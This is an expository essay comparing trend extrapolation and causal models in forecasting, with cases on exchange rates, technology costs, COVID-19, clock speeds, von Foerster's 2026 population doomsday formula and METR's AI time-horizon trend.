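Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of national income, r the short-term interest rate, π expected inflation and T the accumulated trade balance. Asterisks mark the foreign country's variables. The first and simplest theory assumes that prices adjust at once, the second assumes that they adjust slowly, and the third adds trade. The comparison forecast was a random walk, which here means predicting that the exchange rate will stay where it is today.

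Meese and Rogoff first fitted the models to data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast up to twelve months ahead. They then added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until June 1981. They also gave the models the actual later values of money supplies, interest rates and the other inputs, which no real forecaster would have.

The theoretical models still forecast less accurately than simple extrapolation. The table gives typical errors, in percent, for the dollar against the German mark, from versions of the models that use price levels instead of money supplies.

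| Months ahead | No change | Prices adjust at once | Prices adjust slowly | Slow prices and trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| 6 | 8.71 | 9.78 | 11.28 | 10.51 |
| 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |

A few versions of the models did slightly better than a forecast of no change for one currency at one horizon, but none did so consistently. Meese and Rogoff also tried several ways of extrapolating each exchange rate from its own past, including extending its average monthly change, and these generally failed to beat the no-change forecast too. The no-change forecast won but was still poor, with a typical error of 18.3 percent for the Japanese yen after a year.

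In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff tested whether the models had failed because of bad luck in estimating the coefficients. They took a wide range of coefficients from earlier research instead of estimating them, and the models still failed at horizons of less than a year. Meese and Rogoff suspected that oil shocks and policy changes had altered the relationships between the variables, or that the theories left something out, but they couldn't identify a main cause.

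Engel, Mark and West argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* that beating a random walk is too strong a test, because even good models should have little power to forecast exchange rates. Traders act on what they expect, so today's rate already reflects it, and only surprises move the rate. This is a good reason not to expect accurate forecasts from a correct theory, but it is a weaker defense against the 1983 result, because Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of their inputs, which included many of the surprises.

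The theories have since performed better, apparently because central banks changed their behavior. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) added measures of global financial stress to a standard model. From 1999 to 2023, it explained 25 to 30 percent of the monthly variation in the dollar against five currencies and about 40 percent against the Canadian and Australian dollars. When they fitted the model to successive 20-year periods from 1973 onward, the fit was poor in the early periods and then improved almost continuously.

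Engel and Wu credit the improvement to inflation targeting. They argue that before central banks reliably raised interest rates by more than inflation rose, a currency could move just because traders expected it to. Their estimates of when each country changed its policy closely match the timing of the improvement, though the yen and the Swiss franc need separate treatment. This change of policy seems to have made a relationship more dependable, unlike the one that broke the Phillips curve.

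Explaining a month's movement from the same month's interest rates is still much easier than forecasting it. In *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly changes in ten currencies using only information available beforehand. They combined ten measures for each country with six measures of global conditions, and averaged the forecasts of two machine-learning methods. The mean squared error was 1.86 percent lower than that of a no-change forecast, which would reduce a typical miss of 3 percent to 2.97 percent. They estimate that an investor would have valued this small gain at 2 percent a year or more. Most of the gain came in turbulent markets, when exchange rates followed interest rates and inflation more closely.

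A more complex method doesn't help much by itself. Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, used two traditional sets of economic predictors and changed only the method, to a model that turns them into 12,000 variables. With the better set, the model reliably beat a forecast of no change for three of eight currencies, but it did worse than that forecast on average across all eight. The wider range of information in Filippou and colleagues' forecasts may therefore matter more than their use of machine learning.

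### The Makridakis competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized public contests called the M-competitions since 1982. The organizers publish many series of past data, hold back the most recent values and ask entrants to forecast them. The first contest compared 21 methods, generally on 1,001 series. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) explain in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that all the methods were extrapolative because the organizers had no data on causes. The result is evidence about simple and complex extrapolation, but it can't show whether either would beat a good theory.

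Simple methods did well in the first three contests, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. Exponential smoothing, a typical simple method, forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent ones the most weight. More elaborate methods can fit patterns to noise, especially when each series is short.

The fourth contest, M4, had 100,000 series. The software company SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than an average of three simple methods. But the most accurate entries were no longer simple. They combined several methods, and some mixed machine learning with traditional statistics. Averaging helps because different methods make partly different errors, which cancel out.

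Machine learning methods won the fifth contest, M5, in 2020. *M5 accuracy competition* reports that entrants had to predict 42,840 related series of Walmart sales. The best methods fitted one model to many products, so they could learn patterns that no single product's history was long enough to show. Entrants also had data on prices and special events, so the best models used some of the causes of sales. Even so, only 7.5 percent of the teams beat the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. The forecasts also covered just 28 days, during which Walmart's business was unlikely to change much.

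### Technology costs

Tests on technology cover longer periods, and most compare two rules. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law is a model-free trend, whereas Wright's law is closer to a causal model because it includes a possible cause of falling costs, experience in production.

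Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and other rules on past data in 2013. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, according to their summary as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon, typically by 2.5 percent a year. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law misses, the other usually does too, in the same direction and by a similar amount.

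Suppose that, under Wright's law, cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years. Cost then falls about 10.6 percent a year, and extending the time trend gives the same forecast. The two forecasts differ only if production growth changes pace. If total production starts to double every four years, Wright's law implies a decline of 5.4 percent a year, while the time trend still gives 10.6. Forecasters therefore can't tell from past data with steady production growth which law to use when a government is about to subsidize a technology. Wright's law could also fail in that case, because some of the past correlation between production and cost may come from lower costs increasing production.

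Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliable the time trend is. They collected cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer. For each year in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the trend from the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

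### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². The effect of each shock is permanent, as in Roodman's model of world output.

A forecaster who extends this trend τ years ahead makes two kinds of error. The first comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. There will be τ of them, and if they are independent their variances add up to τσ². The second comes from not knowing the drift. The forecaster estimates it as the average of m past changes, and an average of m independent shocks has variance σ²/m. Projecting the estimate forward multiplies any mistake in it by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

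forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a record of 20 yearly changes. The last column uses σ = 0.15, the figure for solar panels, and shows the 95 percent range for actual cost relative to the forecast.

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the estimated drift (τ²/20) | Standard deviation | 95% range: forecast multiplied or divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0σ | 1.4 |
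| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.9σ | 3.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.3σ | 6.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 11.0σ | 25 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the record behind it, most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from uncertainty about the trend. Suppose a cost has fallen about 10 percent a year for 20 years. Extending that trend for another 40 years gives a central forecast of 1/55 of today's cost, but the 95 percent range runs from nearly half of today's cost to about 1/1,400 of it. The forecaster can be fairly sure that the cost will fall, but has little idea how far.

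Real technologies are less predictable than this. Farmer and Lafond found that errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but with about twice the variance, because shocks are not independent and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their correction widens the 40-year range to between 1/4,400 of today's cost and 46 percent above it. Twenty years of steady decline therefore can't rule out a higher cost 40 years later, even if the underlying process stays the same.

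Longer records reduced the errors about as much as they should if each technology's drift is stable. Using 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would probably keep falling about 10 percent a year, and gave a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

The formula also helps explain why no change won for exchange rates while a trend works for solar panels. A forecaster who ignores the drift makes a squared error of τ²μ² instead of τ²σ²/m, so estimating the drift is worthwhile only if

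|μ| > σ/√m

For solar panels, σ/√m is 0.15/√33, or 2.6 percent a year, well below the actual drift of 10 percent. For the dollar against the mark, monthly shocks were about 3.2 percent and the first forecasts used 44 monthly changes, so the drift would have had to exceed 0.48 percent a month, or nearly 6 percent a year, for extending it to beat a forecast of no change. A currency can have a real trend that is too weak to be worth extending. Similarly, a correct causal model can forecast less accurately than an assumption of no change if its effects are small and its coefficients are hard to estimate.

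### Experts, official models and solar power

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) also tests fitted trends, comparing them with expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies. The experts gave ranges of possible costs, and the fitted trends used Moore's or Wright's law. The paper takes both sets of forecasts as they would have stood at various past dates and compares them with actual costs in 2019. The fitted trends' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often.

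The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those from the trends, although their earlier ranges had contained the outcome less often. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same overconfidence in other reviews of expert forecasts. Farmer and Lafond give the example of American nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But extrapolating a trend requires past data. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the comparison by the research center CMCC, points out that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies.

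In the 2019 comparison, costs fell faster than either kind of forecast had predicted for almost every technology, though the trend forecasts missed by less. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason for the faster decline is that policy, society and markets had changed the whole energy sector. Six technologies from one sector are also a small sample, and a single wave of subsidies could have affected most of them.

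Official energy models did worse. These models simulate the whole energy system, including fuels, power plants, demand and policies, and governments use them to plan how to cut emissions. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), most have underestimated how quickly renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. On average, they projected that the cost of solar power systems would fall by 2.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6 percent a year. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year, which adds up to 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent under the average projection.

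Extending the 10 percent yearly decline in solar panel prices would have predicted a fall of about 65 percent. Panels are only part of a solar power system, and the other parts had been getting cheaper more slowly. This comparison therefore makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it was, but it was still much closer than the models.

Many of the detailed models limited how fast solar power could spread or how cheap it could become. Those limits were guesses, and costs had shown no sign of approaching them. Way and colleagues instead used trend methods tested on more than 50 technologies. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. An untested assumption about solar costs had therefore affected the analysis of a major policy question.

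Trend fitting can be biased as well. Forecasts of how widely a technology will spread often use an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves. Before growth starts to slow, many different ceilings fit the data almost equally well, so the forecaster has to base the ceiling on something other than the data.

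### When knowing the mechanism helped

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington forecast deaths in the United States by fitting a curve in which daily deaths fell after the peak about as quickly as they had risen. It estimated when the peak would come from what had happened in Wuhan and other places. In mid-April 2020, its central forecast was about 60,000 deaths by August 4. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April and was above 150,000 by August 4.

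Epidemiologists had a reason to expect a slower decline. In a basic transmission model, while most people are still susceptible, infections change each day at a rate of

(R − 1)/D

where R is the number of people each infected person infects and D is the number of days for which they remain infectious. With R = 2 and D = 7, infections double about every five days. If people then avoid contact and R drops to 0.9, infections do fall, but they take about seven weeks to halve. The decline is ten times slower than the rise, which a symmetrical curve can't reproduce.

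In early May the institute added a transmission model and raised its forecast to about 134,000 deaths. This was much closer to the actual toll, but the new forecast also used several more weeks of data, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the model.

Forecasting with transmission models was difficult too, because R depends on how people behave. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million American deaths if nobody acted to slow the virus. People did act, so the final count couldn't test that projection. The models were more useful for showing the effects of a given change in behavior than for predicting the change. Estee Cramer and colleagues later compared many groups' weekly forecasts of American deaths and found that a combination of the models was the most consistently accurate. Forecasts 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large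 as those one week ahead.

The rapid growth in processor clock speeds ended, as engineers had warned it might. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz in 2004, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years. Another 20 years of the same growth would have produced chips running at over 600,000 megahertz. In 2024, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6,000 megahertz.

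The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, engineers who made a transistor k times smaller in each dimension could also divide C and V by k and multiply f by k. Power per transistor then fell by k², and so did its area, so a square millimeter of chip produced no more heat than before. But transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and by about 2004 engineers could lower V very little further. With V fixed, the same step leaves power per transistor unchanged while its area still shrinks by k². If k is 1.4, heat per square millimeter doubles with every generation. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

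The number of transistors per chip kept growing after 2004, but clock speeds stalled. Both curves had looked smooth and exponential until then, and a forecaster could not have told from their shapes which one was about to stop. The difference was in the physics, because engineers could still make transistors smaller but could not remove the extra heat from faster clocks.

Farmer and Lafond's formula would not have given enough warning, because it measures the uncertainty of a process that continues, and growth in clock speeds had stopped. If clock speeds were as volatile as transistor prices (σ = 0.24), the 95 percent range for a 20-year forecast from the 1978–2004 record would allow a miss by a factor of 16, or about 50 after doubling the variance for correlated shocks. The actual miss was a factor of about 100.

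### The trends that are missing from the data

The technology tests probably make trends look somewhat more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. Those 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, as well as crude oil and corn. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have seen. They also relied on whatever data were available, and people rarely keep decades of cost figures for a technology that failed early.

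Suppose 100 new technologies start to improve, and each has a 3 percent chance every year of stalling for good. After 20 years, about 54 are still improving. A researcher who collects only technologies with 20 years of steady progress will find those 54 and see no stalls in more than 1,000 years of combined records. Yet nearly half of them will stall in the next 20 years.

The bias in the actual tests is smaller, because some of the records that Farmer and Lafond kept contain clear breaks, and these count in the measured errors. The tests show a slight sign of the bias at horizons beyond 11 years, where progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few records are long enough to be sure. Dropping the 13 technologies may also have done little harm to the method, which can forecast a flat or rising cost as easily as a falling one. The exclusion matters more to someone who uses the results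 to argue that a new technology will keep improving.

Selection bias also favors forecasts based on mechanisms here, as it does in the case of Friedman and Phelps. Engineers and journalists have predicted the end of Moore's law many times, usually for physical reasons that sounded convincing. A fair test would count those predictions too.

### The conditions behind each result

The winning method changed with the signal in the data and with how well forecasters understood the causes.

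| Method that did best | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Exchange rates | Weak drift, large shocks, causal effects that are small or unstable |
| Fitted trend | Technology costs | Strong drift, a record about as long as the horizon or longer, no known limit close by |
| Combination of methods | M4 | Many kinds of series, with no single method best for all |
| Complex statistical model | M5 | Thousands of related series, useful data on causes, a short horizon |
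| Mechanism | COVID-19, clock speeds | A cause that had changed or reached a limit, and a mechanism already tested elsewhere |

The last condition separates the physics of chips from the official energy models, though both implied that a fast trend would slow down. Engineers could measure voltage and leakage directly, and the equation for power had worked on every earlier chip. The energy modelers had no comparable evidence for their limits on solar power. Their models were more detailed than a trend, but the detail gave them no advantage because nobody had tested the parts that determined the forecast.

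The exchange-rate models met a different part of the condition. Interest rates and money supplies changed, and Meese and Rogoff gave the models their exact values, but the estimated effects of those changes didn't hold from one period to the next. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size of a cause's effect as well as its direction. Clock speeds were an easier case because a limit stops a trend altogether, so engineers could foresee trouble without calculating a new growth rate.

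## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Clock speeds followed an exponential curve, and only the physics of chips showed that it was about to end. A hyperbolic growth curve, by contrast, reaches infinity on a specific date, and that date has now passed for the best-known forecast of this kind. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, and the population was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

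### How the paper reached its date

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They started from the usual assumption that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people then make the coalition stronger and improve living conditions, so the growth rate rises with the population:

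a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here N is the population and a is its "productivity", the yearly birth rate minus the death rate. Since dN/dt = aN, growth is hyperbolic, and the solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the three constants to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

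The typical error was about 7 percent, which is very small for such a simple formula over about a hundred generations.

The exact day was von Foerster's joke, since the margin of error on t₀ was five and a half years either way and 13 November was his birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. He didn't expect an infinite number of people. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that he was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. According to the historian Alan MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, von Foerster had also trained as a magician, and he never dropped his deadpan manner in public.

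The paper's claims about the curve's reliability were more earnest. It said that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It added that by 1960 the forecast extended only 4 percent beyond the data. That percentage is measured in calendar years, but each doubling on this curve takes about half of the time left before the predicted date. The formula therefore implies about five doublings between the time of Christ and 1960, and infinitely many in the 67 years after that.

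Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the curve into the past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the formula fails that far back, because its assumption that people communicate loses its meaning. They did not look for a similar assumption that might fail in the future.

### The formula against the record

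The table compares the formula with estimates from the United Nations and the World Bank.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 5.8 times too high |

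For a generation after 1960, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's "World population: still ahead of schedule". By then the population growth rate had been falling for years. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the peak rate at 2.1 percent in 1970, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen places the peak in the early 1960s.

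The milestones that Johansen and Sornette list show that population growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s. The population was above the formula's curve by then and took another two decades to fall back to it. It rose from 3 to 4 billion between 1960 and 1974, or 2.1 percent a year, when the formula implied 1.7 percent. It reached 5 billion in 1987, after growing 1.7 percent a year against the formula's 2.2, and 6 billion in 1999, after growing 1.5 percent a year against the formula's 3.0.

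This delay explains why people date the failure differently. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, examined growth rates and found the break around 1966. People who compare population totals find it about thirty years later. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, and Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break to around 2000.

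### The broken link between income and children

Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that a population's growth rate reflects its standard of living. This was a fair assumption for most of history, and Kremer's model relies on the same link. The link seemed stronger than ever in the first half of the twentieth century, when better medicine, sanitation and food production let far more children survive and population growth sped up.

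But parents then began to have fewer children. When most children survive, a couple who want two or three no longer need six births. Schooling makes each child more expensive, paid work gives women other uses for their time, and contraception makes it easier to have only the children they want. Demographers call this sequence, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, the demographic transition. While only death rates are falling, the population grows faster and faster. Once birth rates fall too, growth slows, even though people keep getting richer.

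This was a structural break in the equation for a. Larger and richer populations had grown faster, but now they grew more slowly. In Davidson's account, this ended the feedback from output to population. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes the change as the cancellation of the singularity, because technological progress had depended on a growing supply of people.

The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut von Foerster and colleagues wanted. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and past growth left many young adults. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

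### What people could have known in 1960

In *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was correct until it stopped being correct, and that nobody knew this at the time. Nobody knew when the peak would come, but people in 1960 had good reasons to expect one.

*Science* published letters from mathematicians and demographers, some of whom called the paper ridiculous or plainly absurd, as Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026) recounts. Von Foerster defended his mathematics. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, then learned that it was a joke and had to revise his answer in a hurry. Calling the paper absurd didn't help predict when the forecast would fail, since von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite either. The critics' better argument was that there are practical limits on how fast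 people can multiply, which IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) lists among the objections.

A short calculation shows how much that argument could have achieved. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. If that rate had continued and nobody had ever died, the population would have grown by 3.5 percent a year. The formula's growth rate is

0.99 / (2026.87 − t)

which passes 3.5 percent in 1998. After that, even the complete abolition of death could not have kept the population on the curve unless women had more children than in 1960. At 50 births per 1,000, which is about as high as national birth rates go, the limit arrives in 2007. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14 percent a year. The curve therefore had to fail about two decades or more before its final date, and anyone with a table of birth rates could have worked this out.

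Demographers could do better than set a limit. Frank Notestein had described the demographic transition in 1945, and Europe had already been through most of it. Demographers could also project a population from its births and deaths. They divided it by age and sex, estimated how many people in each group would die and how many children the women would have, and repeated the calculation for later years. Many of the women who would have children in the 1970s were already alive in 1960, which limited the possible error over the next few decades.

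In 1958 the United Nations published a medium projection of about 3.8 billion people for 1975 and 6.3 billion for 2000. Both figures were closer to the actual population than the formula's 3.6 and 6.9 billion. The UN's 1951 projections were much worse because demographers had underestimated how fast death rates would fall. They went no higher than about 3.6 billion for 1980, when the formula gave 4.0 billion and the actual figure was 4.4 billion. IBTimes UK reports that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographic projections, which is true of older ones like those from 1951. Knowing the mechanism of population growth improved forecasts only once demographers had good estimates of how quickly its components, such as death rates, were changing.

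In November 1960, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the forecast in Time, wrote to von Foerster and identified the variable that would change. In the letter, which MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers, she wrote that women had only "half safe" birth control and no real choice. She argued that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have just the children they wished to. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it. She gave no figures or dates, and wider access to birth control was only one cause of the decline, but she considered what produces births, which the paper's equation left out.

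### New curves for the same population

Two reassessments from 2025 confirm that population grew hyperbolically, but for about 300 years rather than two thousand. Yakovenko finds that this growth lasted from about 1700 to 2000, and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues from about 1680 to 1966. Before that, growth was much slower and sometimes stopped, as it did for over 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire. Later population estimates also fit the original formula less well. The formula implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while Johansen and Sornette use a figure of about 300 million.

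The end date was less certain than the published margin suggested. Johansen and Sornette let it vary freely in a simple fit to data up to 1998 and got 2078. A more elaborate formula gave 2052, give or take ten years. Mokslas plius shows that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

Both reassessments replace the broken hyperbola with another curve. Yakovenko rounds off the infinity:

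N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 263 billion person-years. This gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues instead find that since 1966 the population has grown roughly in proportion to (t − 1919)^1.1, so that growth slows but never stops. Extended to 2100, the first curve gives 3.4 billion people and the second about 15 billion. Both fit the recent totals well, and the data up to now can't decide between them.

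Yakovenko's curve falls by 2.4 billion people between its peak around 2030 and 2062. About 60 million people die each year, so at that rate a loss that large would take 40 years even if nobody were born. The United Nations already puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion, slightly above his peak, although he fitted his curve to World Bank figures that run a little lower. His curve falls as quickly as it rose because its formula is symmetrical, like the first curve for COVID-19 deaths. It also puts the fastest growth in 1998, at 1.6 percent, three decades after growth actually peaked at about 2.1 percent. Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two later than 2030, but the steepness of the decline is less believable than its timing.

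The infinity may come from the choice of mathematics. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) point out that it depends on treating change as continuous, and Roodman made a similar point about his own curve. Starting with 3 billion people in 1960, rounding k to 1 and applying the growth equation once every 25 years, about a generation, gives 4.3 billion in 1985, 6.8 billion in 2010 and 13 billion in 2035. This removes the infinity, but the forecast for 2035 is still far too high because changing the size of the time steps doesn't account for falling birth rates.

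Yakovenko also organized a conference in Vienna on 12 and 13 November 2026 to mark the date. Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* page said the conference would discuss the value and the nonsense in predictions like von Foerster's, and raise awareness of an approaching population peak. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many participants laughed at the old forecast, but that the discussion turned to whether warnings can prevent what they predict. Participants cited acid rain and the ozone layer as cases where warnings had led governments to act.

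It is fair to count the result against von Foerster, because population growth slowed too soon for his warning to have been the cause. Growth peaked within ten years of the paper, and perhaps within three, and one article could not have changed family size around the world in that time. Birth rates had also been falling in some countries since the nineteenth century.

### A failed trend or a signal of change

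Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the trend, so their forecast is not a simple example of a trend failing for lack of one. They argued that cooperation raised living standards and that higher living standards raised population growth. The second step was already wrong in much of the world. In 1960 Europeans were far richer than Latin Americans, but Europe's population was growing much more slowly. The close fit to world population concealed this error because poor countries with falling death rates dominated the total. A comparison between countries would have exposed it well before 2026.

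Johansen and Sornette defend the curve on different grounds. They say that singularities are mathematical idealizations that don't occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the ideal equations, it rotates ever faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up almost as predicted until friction abruptly stops it. On this view, the slowdown since 1970 is consistent with the curve because it shows that humanity has begun the transition. The slowdown came about 80 years before their date of 2052, a gap they describe as only 4 percent of the period they studied.

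The percentage is small because they divide by two thousand years. If the hyperbola held only from 1680 to 1966, as Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find, 80 years is 28 percent of that period. Every hyperbolic trend in a finite world must change before its singularity, so the arrival of a change is weak evidence that this curve had predictive value. The curve also doesn't show what kind of change to expect. Johansen and Sornette's list of possibilities included a severe recession, a balance with nature and the colonization of other planets. They also applied a similar curve to share prices and forecast that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024.

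Their reading still has some value for a forecaster. Someone in 1960 who extended growth at a steady 2 percent would have expected about 11 billion people in 2026 and no change in the pattern. The hyperbola implied that the acceleration of the previous centuries could not last another lifetime. Combined with the limit set by birth rates, it implied an end by about 1998, or 2007 at the latest. That forecast would have been correct, though it would not have shown that the acceleration would end within only a few years.

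## AI trend lines as a test of both views

Von Foerster's curve took decades to fail, but AI changes fast enough for people to score many forecasts within a year or two. Trend extrapolators and causal modellers have both made plenty of forecasts about AI, and neither group has been consistently right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI trend that forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimated the task length at which a model fails half the time. They called that length the model's 50 percent time horizon.

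METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an h of 2 hours 17 minutes and succeeded 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks. These figures imply a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 27 percent of eight-hour ones.

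The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR also compares models with people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code may need far less time than they do.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. Extending the trend, they predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Later estimates put the pace of growth higher.

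| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days, or 6.1 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days, or 4.4 months |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Recent models | Tenfold a year, or 3.6 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

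*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour, it would have reached about seven hours. The original trend correctly predicted growth, but after 20 months it was too low by a factor of almost four. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the first forecast.

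Causal arguments about the near term have not done better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) would speed up progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, much closer to the old trend. After METR enlarged its task set in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that progress would instead slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. By November 2026 the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

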